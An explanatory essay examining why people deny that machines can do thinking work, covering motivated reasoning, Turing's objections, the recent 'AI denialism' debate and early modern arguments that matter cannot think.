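# Why people deny that machines could do thinking work: motives, intuitions and the dispute over the Turing Test

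## What is being denied, and what denial means

The question of whether a machine can think is older than the computer. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of reckoning, like addition and subtraction, while René Descartes held that the mind is different in kind from the body and from any mechanism. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question with a practical trial, the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The dispute has since spread well beyond philosophy because it now affects thinking work, which is work that people do mainly with the mind, paid or unpaid, such as writing, programming, diagnosis, research or legal argument.

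Many people hold that machines cannot or will not match humans at thinking work. This report calls that view denial, without implying that it is wrong or held in bad faith. Some deniers give philosophical reasons. Critics, including Turing, have suspected that some deniers are motivated by fear or pride.

Most of the machines in question today are language models, neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models are improving quickly at the skills AI research requires and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group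 Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Four claims about one legal brief

Suppose a law firm gives a language model the file on a contract dispute and asks for a brief. A senior partner checks it line by line. The precedents exist and fit the case, the argument is coherent, and she would have been content to get such a brief from a good junior colleague.

She has now accepted that a machine can match people's results on at least this thinking task. This is the performance claim. It concerns only the results, so anyone competent to judge briefs can check it, though one good brief doesn't show how often the program would write a bad one.

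She may still deny that the program understood the dispute. Perhaps it combined phrases that lawyers often combine, without grasping what a contract is or what the client could lose. The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument is the best-known defence of this position, was willing to grant that a program could perform perfectly, but he denied that running it amounts to understanding anything.

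Further questioning might persuade her that the program understands contract law. Suppose it can explain which argument would fail without a certain clause, and points out that a precedent the other side relies on helps the client. She could accept that it understands and still deny, without contradicting herself, that it is conscious. On this view, the program has no experiences, so drafting the brief was neither tedious nor satisfying for it.

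Even if she came to believe that the program is conscious, she could still expect the firm to keep its junior lawyers. The court might require a human signature. Clients might want a person they can call or sue. The firm might use the time it saves to take on more cases. Whether machines replace people in their jobs depends on law, prices and habit as well as what the machines can do.

The claims can also be true or false in other combinations. Most people think a dog is conscious, but it cannot draft a brief. A firm could replace its junior lawyers with a program that writes worse briefs, if those briefs cost little enough. So it matters which claim a piece of evidence bears on. Test scores are evidence about performance and hardly any evidence about consciousness. Even a good argument that no program is conscious would not protect a junior lawyer's job, because the firm pays for briefs.

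### Two views of what a mind is

People who disagree about whether a machine could understand or feel anything often disagree about what a mind is. Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different kinds of things, while materialists hold that the mind is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 22% accepted or leaned towards dualism and 51% towards materialism. Even dualism's opponents generally agree that it is intuitively appealing.

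A dualist need not deny that machines can do thinking work. She can read a machine's brief, judge it excellent, and still hold that there was no mind behind it. To conclude that a machine will write bad briefs, she must also believe that good briefs require whatever non-physical thing the machine lacks.

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple example in which pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (if no stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity plays that role. On this theory, if a state in a silicon machine played the same role, the machine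 would be in pain too.

Functionalism differs from the view that behaviour alone settles whether something has a mental state. A skilled actor can behave exactly as if in pain without feeling any, and a determined patient can be in pain without showing it. Functionalists also consider how inner states connect to one another. A person who believes it will rain will fetch an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Early functionalists described such connections with a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it moves to state S2 and produces output O1". The same input can therefore lead to different outputs, depending on the machine's current state.

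In the law firm example, a functionalist cannot tell from the brief alone whether the program understands it. She would want to know whether anything inside the program plays the role that the belief "this contract is void" plays in a lawyer, feeding into other conclusions and changing when the facts change. Functionalism allows that a machine could have a mind, but leaves open whether any particular machine has one. It is also compatible with dualism, since non-physical states could in principle play the same roles, though most functionalists have been materialists.

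### Never, not this way, or not soon

A lawyer who says that no machine can do her job may mean that such a machine is impossible in principle. She may mean only that present methods will not produce one, though others might. Or she may be predicting that none will be built soon, though one might be eventually.

Someone who says that machines could not do thinking work even in principle needs an argument about machines as such, or about minds. The blunders of existing programs give little support to this claim, because the next program may not make them. A single machine that does the work would refute a denial about performance, but not one about understanding or consciousness, because the denier never said the work would be bad.

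A denial that machines could do thinking work with present methods depends on facts about those methods. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that this is harder to do where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A doubter could argue that if the method needs checkable answers, work without them will stay with people. That conclusion fails if skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, and how far it does is an open question. It also fails if engineers find another method, even if the doubter was right about the limits of this one.

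No one can usefully dispute the claim that machines will not do thinking work soon until it specifies a task and a date. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho to hand over his own job to AI. The AI failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Someone who thinks machines can never do research could cite the failures and leave out the forecast.

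Both deniers and enthusiasts confuse claims of different strengths. A denier points out that a model produced a fake citation last month and concludes that machines will never do thinking work, when the example supports at most "not yet". An enthusiast refutes "never" and thinks he has shown that machines will do such work soon.

### Refusing to use AI

Someone who declines to use AI may have no view about what it can do. In *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI*, Downes and Mines complain that writers on the subject routinely attribute refusal to fear or ignorance. Their own case rests on the value of effort. They argue that people develop themselves by mastering something difficult, and show how much they care by taking trouble, as when a husband nurses his wife through a long illness. People also live in societies that teach them to see hard work as a moral good and shirking as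 a fault.

A person can refuse to use AI for any of these reasons without denying that it performs well. Downes and Mines grant that AI can make a picture very efficiently, but say this doesn't help a person who wants to be a painter. They also grant that an AI-written condolence note may be eloquent, but say the recipient may still find something missing.

Their point about hard work is the weakest of the three as a defence of refusal. They describe the moral value of work as a deep-seated social assumption, which explains why someone might feel uneasy about handing work over but does less to show that the unease is justified. They also do not show how many refusers act on such reasons, and a person who values effort can also be afraid for her job. But the painter is a coherent case, and they need only one to show that refusal is different from denial.

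Moral objection is different because the objector may want other people to refrain as well. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about occupations drawn from a list of 940. Respondents rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was, then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, so much of the resistance depended on doubts about performance. But respondents still objected to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even when told to assume that AI would do it better.

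This separates "can" from "should" about as cleanly as a questionnaire could. But a respondent who thinks a machine therapist is absurd may be unable to imagine a good one and may keep rating the bad one she has in mind. The survey also measured what people would support, not what they expect to happen, and a person can expect machines to take over childcare while thinking it an outrage.

People can refuse to use AI even when they believe it will do the job well. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Europe, in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some deliberately produced poor work to make the AI look ineffective. Workers who were confident that it was ineffective would have had little reason to do this. The 29% figure deserves some caution,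 because Writer, a company that sells AI, helped run the survey, and the definition of sabotage included pasting company information into unapproved AI tools, which is not a refusal to use AI.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

When someone denies that machines can do thinking work, a critic can reply to the reasons or ask why the person believes it. The usual psychological explanation for the belief is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to be accurate, which tends to make people think harder, from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion search memory for facts and rules that support it and do not realise how one-sided the search has been. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do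 well recalls her successes more readily than her failures.

Kunda argues that people are not free to believe whatever they like. They try to construct a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. A lawyer who wants programs to be bad at law will therefore need evidence, such as bad briefs by programs that the lawyer can recall.

She might also remember them for an innocent reason. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without mentioning motives, since people may reach a flattering conclusion just because their existing beliefs make it seem likely. If the lawyer tried a program a few years ago and it was dreadful, her low expectations are an ordinary inference from out-of-date evidence. To other people, and probably to her, this would look much like wishful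 thinking. We can't tell which of the two is at work just from the fact that a belief is convenient for the person who holds it.

If the critic is right about the motive, that explains what caused the belief but does not show that it is false. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates this with the speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who wanted to reject the ideas would have to find fault with Marx's reasons for them.

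Causes are not always irrelevant, however. If a person settles what to believe by tossing a coin, and then learns that this is how she came by the belief, she ought to give it up. Kahane calls a process like the coin toss "off track", meaning that it has no connection with the truth of the matter. An argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it is a debunking argument, and his version has two premises. For the lawyer they would run as follows:

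- She believes that no program can do her work because she fears for her income.
- Fear for one's income is an off-track process: it would produce this belief whether or not programs could do the work.
- Therefore her belief is unjustified.

The causal premise is stronger than it seems, because the fear has to explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for good evidence. If fear drove her to test a dozen programs carefully, and her belief now rests on those tests, the argument fails, even though she would never have looked into the matter without the fear. If the argument succeeds, it shows only that she is not entitled to her belief, and programs may still be unable to do her work. Kahane adds that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. An investor whose savings are in AI companies also has a motive, in her case to believe that the programs are excellent.

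The origin of a belief can also count in its favour. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement discusses arguments that infer how likely a belief is to be true from the best explanation of why people hold it. If the best explanation of the lawyers' low opinion is that they have read many bad briefs by machines, their opinion is some evidence that the briefs are bad.

How much the lawyer's motives and intuitions matter depends on which claim she is denying. People can check whether a program writes good briefs, and once they have, her motives hardly bear on the answer. Kahane thinks debunking is most forceful where people have no further reasons to give and fall back on intuition, and he mentions consciousness as a subject where philosophers have relied on it heavily. If someone says that a machine simply could not feel anything, and her only argument is that this seems obvious,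 an explanation of why it seems obvious could do more to weaken her claim.

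## The case that denial comes from fear and pride

In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer that still existed mostly on paper. He expected it to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", a word that then meant people who did calculations for a living. He divided those who would run the machine into servants, who would feed it punched cards, and masters, who would write its programs. The masters could lose their jobs too, because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write a program to carry it out. Turing thought they might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion.

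Three months earlier Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of the laboratory where Turing worked, had told readers of The Times that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Turing was now telling a room of mathematicians that the machines might do some of their thinking. But he raised the masters' resistance only as a possibility and named nobody, and he described something closer to a trade guarding its secrets than to a mistaken belief. A master who talks gibberish to protect his job may know that a machine could do it, as may the workers who said in a 2026 survey that they had deliberately made their company's AI look bad.

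### From guarding a job to believing a comfort

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing listed five objections to the possibility of an intelligent machine. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought this was at least as common among intellectuals as among other people, since "they have more to lose". The second was a religious feeling that building such a machine would be irreverent. He called both objections "purely emotional" and saw no need to refute them, though he thought that producing the machines would probably have some effect. The other three were arguments that machinery had so far been very limited, that theorems of logic restrict what any machine can prove, and that whatever intelligence a machine shows is really its maker's.

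In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) described what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. The objector thinks the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful and concludes, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." The argument fails because dreadful things do happen. Turing thought people seldom put it so openly, but that the feeling affects most people who think about the question. He expected it to be strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered consolation rather than a refutation, suggesting that it might be found in the transmigration of souls.

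One of Turing's opponents, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, came close to saying this openly in a 1949 lecture. He warned that the idea of thinking like machines suits political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and weakens religious beliefs that support good conduct. Even if he was right, these effects have no bearing on whether machines can think. But Jefferson also made an argument about whether a machine could feel anything, which Turing answered at length.

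Turing returned to the subject in two BBC talks in 1951. In one he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but said their fear was probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In the other he said that if machines came to outthink us we should "feel greatly humbled", and that the prospect could reasonably cause anxiety. He remarked that speakers on this subject usually comforted their audience by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but he declined to do so himself. His remark suggests that denial could spread even among people who aren't very frightened, because speakers have a reason to say such things if audiences like to hear them.

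Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. Some treat it as gentle mockery or comic exaggeration. Others read it as satire aimed at powerful intellectuals, who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would mechanize intellectual work, turn intellectuals into ordinary people, and spread power more evenly. This fits his 1947 remarks about masters and servants very well, but it fits the 1950 paper less well, because there he says the feeling affects "most of us".

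Whether or not Turing was being satirical, he gave no figures and hardly any cases. He did make one testable prediction, that intellectuals would resist the idea of thinking machines more than other people. Even if they do, it would be hard to know why. A mathematician has more pride invested in mathematics than a bus driver has, but she also knows more about what it involves, and either the pride or the knowledge could make her doubt that a machine can do it.

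### An explanation in which nobody is afraid

Turing's second explanation for denial was that people were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen. They often told him, usually without support, that a machine could never have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that a man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, all of them ugly and each useless for anything even slightly different from its one narrow job, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. He compared this man to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

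He had made much the same point in 1947, when he said that "acting like a machine" had come to mean a lack of adaptability because past machines had very little storage. This explanation doesn't require fear or pride, because it treats deniers as reasoning from evidence. Their mistake, if they make one, is to trust too small a sample.

Something similar could be true now, with the sample skewed the other way. Programmers learn early that computers have no common sense and cannot follow ordinary speech, so a machine that can hold a conversation astonishes them. People who have spent twenty years typing half-formed questions into search engines never learned how hard conversation was for computers. They may underrate a chatbot, which can look to them like a somewhat better search engine, because they thought earlier software was more capable than it was.

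How someone reacts to a better machine is imperfect evidence of whether he denied machine thinking out of pride or by generalising from earlier machines. Someone who was only generalising should be more likely to change his mind, while someone protecting his pride should be more likely to look for faults in the new machine. But a careful person doesn't drop a well-supported generalisation after one counterexample, and Turing expected working machines to have some effect even on the emotional objectors.

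### How a wish can bend a judgment

Francis Bacon described motivated reasoning in 1620. Once a belief pleases the mind, he wrote, the mind draws everything else to support it. It overlooks or disregards counterexamples, or "makes fine distinctions" to get rid of them. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) quote the passage in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*.

Motivated reasoning is hardest to see in fine distinctions. Suppose the senior partner from the earlier example reads two briefs written by a language model. The first is bad, and she accepts it as a fair sample of what such programs do. The second is good, and she asks whether a colleague tidied it up, whether the case was unusually easy, and whether the program had seen a similar brief in training. These are all sensible questions, but she is biased because she asks them only about the good brief, holding unwelcome evidence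 to a stricter standard than welcome evidence.

She would not notice this. Kunda points out that the same person, with a different wish, would probably have recalled different facts and rules, and might even have justified the opposite conclusion. If the partner's firm had just invested its savings in a legal AI company, she might have asked whether the bad brief was a fluke.

It is less clear what triggers this process. Kunda allows that any wish about the outcome could. Hutmacher and colleagues think the best guide is how closely the belief is tied to a person's identity. In their example, a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist the news because she enjoys coffee, or because she sees herself as a coffee drinker. If the second explanation is right, money may matter less than the critics of denial suppose. A partner close to retirement, whose income is safe, could still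 resist the idea that a program has judgment like hers, because she is proud of her judgment. Turing said something similar about intellectuals. But Hutmacher and colleagues also cite experiments that found a similar bias in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity, so identity may not be necessary.

Intelligence and training offer limited protection against motivated reasoning. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. He finds this humbling, though he says it doesn't humble people who see the bias only in those who disagree with them.

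Expecting to justify a judgment to others helps somewhat. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to do so relied less on first impressions when they judged guilt in a mock murder trial, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. So the partner would do better to promise her colleagues a written verdict before she opens the brief than afterwards. In another study, though, people who expected to justify themselves paid more attention to irrelevant details, and their predictions got worse.

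None of this research provides a way to tell whether a particular person's judgment is motivated. Hutmacher and colleagues list this among the questions their field has yet to settle. Psychologists cannot reliably identify motivated judgment in a laboratory, yet some critics claim to identify it in strangers from a newspaper column or an online post.

### "AI denialism"

By the end of 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton had sorted AI's critics into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think "AI is fake and it sucks". His main complaint was that the second camp was fixated on the technology's current limits and so missed how fast it was improving. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about both who the sceptics were and what they believed.

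A year later Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, offered an explanation for the denial in *The rise of AI denialism*, published on Big Think in late 2025. He made the same case in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. Commentators had begun to say that AI progress had hit a wall, that its output was "slop" and that the boom was a bubble. Rosenberg thinks the public believes these claims because it wants to. He writes that denial is the first stage of grief and that people are grieving in advance for the loss of their "cognitive supremacy". He calls the talk of a bubble "a societal defense mechanism".

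He was right that progress had not stopped. METR's 2026 finding that models were still improving quickly is enough to show this without any theory of grief. His other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey in which 85% of organisations had raised their spending on AI in 2025, but spending would also be high in a bubble.

Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed the stages of grief to describe how people face death. Rosenberg applies them by analogy, without evidence that people who call AI output slop are going through anything similar. He also offers another explanation, that the public mood turned after OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reviews, mostly from casual users who judged it by its surface flaws. People who draw conclusions from the flaws they happen to see are generalizing from limited experience, as Turing's English children did, and are not necessarily grieving.

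Another difficulty with fear as an explanation is that Rosenberg is afraid too. He has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade and feels that AI is getting too smart too fast. Turing also admitted to some anxiety. Fear makes some people ignore a danger and others see it everywhere, so anyone who attributes denial to fear has to explain why it affects the deniers one way and their critics the other. Pride is a better explanation in this respect, since it is hard to see how wounded pride would lead anyone to exaggerate what machines can do.

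In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk distinguishes three forms of denial in the press: claims that AI is incompetent, that it is a "stochastic parrot" which matches patterns without understanding them, and that it will not have much effect on the economy. He calls attempts to play AI down "little more than cope", meaning a story people tell themselves to feel better.

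These are different claims, and Mounk answers some better than others. Against the charge of incompetence, he can point to what the programs do, though he grants that they still invent quotations when he asks them to find one. Against the parrot argument, he says that a program that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it does it. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the programs will perform badly, but someone who thinks they perform well without understanding can accept all of it. He expects the economic gains to arrive late because firms have to reorganise first. He may be right, but a person who doubts this could be making an honest forecast.

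Mounk's main example is an essay in The New Yorker by Jia Tolentino, who found AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. She can't have been generalising from her own disappointing experience with it. But much of what Mounk quotes from her expresses distaste for AI rather than denial that it works.

Mounk's discussion of medicine comes closest to what Turing said about the masters. He says studies suggest that AI now matches the most skilled doctors at many key tasks, yet practice has hardly changed, because the rules are strict and medical professionals "have every incentive to avoid being replaced". His argument is about why hospitals have been slow to change, and it would hold even if every doctor privately agreed with him about what the programs can do.

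People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe have a practical reason to care about this denial, since nobody fears a machine they think is useless. Some of them suspect that the denial comes more from dislike than from fear. Most people find it hard to believe that something they detest also works well. If firms then keep AI away from customers who hate it, or give them only the cheapest version, those customers will never use a system that might change their minds. The evidence for this is thin so far. Some Reddit users have dismissed apparently real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated, but such suspicion is sometimes reasonable because makers of robot videos do sometimes fake them.

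### Whose motives count

The lawyer Richard Stevens answered Rosenberg in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, January 2026). He says denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, while denial in the grief sense is a common reaction to bad news. He argues that Rosenberg switches from one meaning to the other, making people who merely disagree with Rosenberg seem both wrong and unwell. Stevens also notes that the Big Think article names no denialists. He calls the tactic "poisoning the well", which means turning an audience against someone before it has heard them.

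Stevens is right on the main point. The claim that "AI systems never improve" would be denialism by his definition, and he can fairly ask who makes it. But the fallacy is offering a motive instead of a reply, and Rosenberg does reply to some of the doubters' arguments. When they argue that true creativity needs an inner drive, for instance, he answers that this defines creativity by how people experience it and ignores the quality of the work. A critic can suggest a motive and also reply to the argument, in which case the reply should be judged on its own merits.

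Stevens has commitments too, as a fellow of a centre at the Discovery Institute, which publishes Mind Matters and asks its readers for money to defend "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". An organisation with that aim has a motive to welcome claims that machines fall short, but anyone who rejected his argument for that reason would be doing what he complains of.

People who build and sell AI have long had motives too. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that the name began as marketing. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a proposal for a summer project in 1956 because they needed a label that would cover various problems and appeal to their funder. Her history is useful, but like Rosenberg's appeal to grief, it doesn't settle what machines can do, because something with an inflated name can still work.

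Commercial motives also push in different directions. One would expect a company to exaggerate how good its product is. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* accuses big AI companies of arguing that AI is dangerous in order to block free competitors. Others have an interest in calling AI safe, and Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, uses "deniers" for people who play down the risks. Futrelle would therefore apply the word to an executive who thinks AI is both brilliant and harmless, even though that executive opposes what Rosenberg calls denial.

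A person's stake in AI can be a poor predictor of what he says about it. Rosenberg argued the side against AI at a public debate in 2026, according to Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026), even though he heads an AI company and might seem to have reason to promote the technology.

### How much a motive takes away

Simple arithmetic shows how a person's motive affects the weight their claim deserves. If machines can do 100 of 200 tasks, a listener who has not yet heard from anyone should put the chance that machines cannot do a given task at 50%.

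An expert with nothing to gain either way says "machines cannot do this" of 120 tasks. She is right in 90 cases and wrong in 30. So when she says it of a particular task, the listener should raise the probability that machines cannot do it from 50% to 75%.

An expert with a stake in the answer says more often that a machine cannot do a task. She says it about 95 of the 100 tasks that machines cannot do and 85 of the 100 that they can. She is right in 95 of those 180 cases, so her statement raises the probability that a machine cannot do a given task from 50% to only about 53%. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely the expert is to make the statement when it is true than when it is false. That ratio is 0.9 to 0.3, or 3, for the first expert and 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.1, for the second.

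Her denial is now very weak evidence, but it still raises the listener's confidence that machines cannot do the task from 50% to 53%. To treat it as evidence that machines *can* do the task, the listener would have to think she says "cannot" more often when it is false than when it is true, and fear for her job wouldn't make her do that. At worst, she says it equally often in both cases, and the listener stays at 50%. Her belief is then off track in Kahane's sense.

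If ten experts with the same stake judged independently and all said "cannot", together they would count for about as much as the one disinterested expert. In practice they count for less, because colleagues who share a motive tend to go wrong about the same tasks. The same reasoning applies to ten people who sell AI and all say that it can.

The expert with a stake is more believable when she concedes that machines can do a task than when she denies it. She concedes it in only 20 of the 200 cases and is right in 15 of those, so her concession should leave the listener 75% confident that machines can do the task. A lawyer who says against her own interest that the program's brief was good deserves about as much attention as a neutral expert who says it was bad.

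These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A critic who accuses an expert of fear is in effect claiming that her figure for false denials is nearer 0.85 than 0.3, and should give evidence for it. The calculation also applies only when she gives no reasons for her denial. If she points to a mistake in the machine's brief, anyone can check it.

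## The case that matter cannot think

Some people deny that machines can think because machines consist of matter and, they argue, matter cannot think. This objection applies however well a machine performs. In 1692 the English clergyman Richard Bentley preached a sermon called *Matter and Motion cannot think*, and philosophers argued about the question for decades. They were mostly concerned with the human soul and whether it could outlive the body, but a proof that no arrangement of matter can think would also apply to computers.

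### Descartes's prediction

Descartes argued in *Discourse on the method* (1637) that matter alone could do a great deal. He thought the human body was a machine made by God, and that digestion, memory, dreams and many movements of the limbs needed no soul. He considered animals to be only machines of this kind, and thought that nobody could tell a real ape from a machine with the same organs and outward shape.

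He thought conversation would reveal that a machine in human form was not a person. Its builder might make it utter words, or cry out when someone touched it in a certain place. But it would never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. He did not think the machine would fail for lack of the right organs, because parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, and people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to make themselves understood.

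Descartes argued that the machine would also fail in unfamiliar situations, even if it did some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time. He called reason "an universal instrument" that works on any occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

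These are predictions about behaviour, so people can check them. The prediction about conversation was wrong, since language models give relevant answers to almost anything people write to them. The other prediction assumed that a new task needs new machinery, but Turing explained that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can do the work of any other if someone gives it the right program. Nobody in 1637 had much reason to expect that. People still dispute whether one machine can act sensibly in every situation, and the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees plainly could not.

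Descartes predicted that no machine could hold a conversation, and he used conversation to distinguish people, who he thought had rational souls, from animals, which he thought had none. If a machine without a soul can hold a conversation, a dualist can give up the prediction and still believe in the soul, but he can no longer use conversation to show that other people have souls.

Descartes was open about why the question mattered to him. He thought that, apart from denying God, no error was more likely to lead "feeble minds" away from virtue than believing that animals have souls like ours, because people who believed it would expect nothing after death. A critic could call this a motive for denial, but his prediction about conversation was wrong whatever his motive.

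### Inside the mill

A machine that talks is no problem for Leibniz, in *Monadology* (1714). He asked the reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, and then to imagine it enlarged until a person could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, by which he meant things without parts, and never to machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

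1. Inside a machine there are only parts that move and push one another.
2. Nobody could explain a perception by the shapes and movements of such parts.
3. If nobody could explain it in that way, a machine cannot have it.
4. Therefore no machine perceives anything.

In a cruder version of the argument, the mill doesn't think because no part of it thinks. That is bad reasoning, since a mill can grind flour even though no single part can do it alone. Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, argues that Leibniz's own argument was more careful, and that its doubtful step is from "nobody could explain it" to "it is impossible".

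Leibniz knew that people often fail to understand things that are possible. He thought we could rule out only what is absolutely unintelligible, because God would not create a world with connections that no creature could understand. But he gave no reliable way to tell what is absolutely unintelligible from what we don't understand at the moment.

He made the same kind of argument about gravity. Nobody could explain by pushes and collisions how one body attracts another at a distance, so he concluded that matter has no such power by nature. Duncan points out that Newton was closer to the truth, but that this doesn't refute the argument about minds. Physicists made sense of gravity by no longer requiring every explanation to involve pushing, and it isn't clear that adding other forces would help explain a perception. Still, the gravity case shows that even a very able philosopher can be wrong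 about what can't be explained.

Leibniz may have had further reasons. Lodge, in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, notes that he said elsewhere that calling something inconceivable proves nothing unless one shows where it conflicts with reason. Lodge suggests two conflicts he may have had in mind:

- **Unity.** Leibniz defined perception as the representation of many things in something that has no parts, and every machine has parts. A mirror can contain an accurate image of a room without perceiving the room, and he thought traces in the brain could do no better.
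- **Activity.** To perceive is to do something, and Leibniz's opponents thought of matter as passive, able only to pass on motion that it had received.

A materialist can reject both ways of filling the gap in the argument. She has no reason to accept a definition of perception that excludes brains from the start, and physicists no longer think of matter as passive in that way.

### Locke on what nobody can conceive

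Leibniz had worked out an earlier version of the mill argument in reply to John Locke. Locke wrote in *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*, a chapter of his 1690 *Essay*, that we may never know whether a merely material being can think. He saw no contradiction in supposing that God had given suitably arranged matter the power to think.

The usual alternative was that God had joined an immaterial, thinking soul to the body. Locke thought this was about as hard to understand as thinking matter. Nobody can conceive how movements in the body cause pain in a soul any better than how they cause it in the body itself. He thought it unfair to reject one view because it is inconceivable and then "take refuge" in another that is just as inconceivable.

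Locke said that he was only denying that philosophers had proved the soul immaterial, and that he did not want to weaken anyone's belief that it was. He also thought that matter could have the power of thought only if God gave it. Leibniz objected that this explained thought by a miracle. But one could consistently replace God in Locke's suggestion with a basic law of nature under which certain arrangements of matter have thoughts, although it would be unsatisfying that the law had no further explanation.

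Locke's caution applies equally to people who believe in machine minds. Even if nobody can show that a computer lacks thoughts, that is not evidence that it has any.

### Clarke and Collins

In 1706 Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and a close ally of Newton, tried to prove that matter cannot think, which Locke had said nobody could prove. Anthony Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had been Locke's friend, replied. Their exchange lasted until 1708 and filled more than 400 pages.

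*Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield, 1977) sets out Clarke's argument, which goes from parts to wholes. Every material thing has parts, because God at least could divide it. The qualities of a whole result from qualities of the same sort in its parts, as the height of a wall results from the heights of its bricks and mortar. So if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to result from something like consciousness in its particles. But a person is not made up of many smaller thinkers, and nothing in the particles seems to resemble consciousness. Clarke concluded that whatever is conscious has no parts and is not material.

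Collins attacked the claim about wholes. In a passage reprinted in Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?*, he accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance. Clarke knew that matter has size and motion but, in Collins's view, had assumed without proof that it has no other kinds of powers. Collins thought that parts with different powers might combine to produce a power that none of them has alone, which philosophers now call an emergent property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* gives two of his examples. A rose can produce a sweet smell in us, but its particles separately cannot. A small change to one part of an eye can destroy its power to contribute to sight, even though every fragment of the eye still has a size.

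Clarke replied that the smell is in the mind of the person who smells the rose, not in the rose itself. He treated magnetism and gravity as mere names for the effects of something else (for gravity, God's continual action), and he said the eye's power to see was not a real property either. Collins pointed out that a round body need not have round parts. Clarke answered that its parts still have shapes, so this is only shape coming from shape, which is quite different from consciousness coming from motion.

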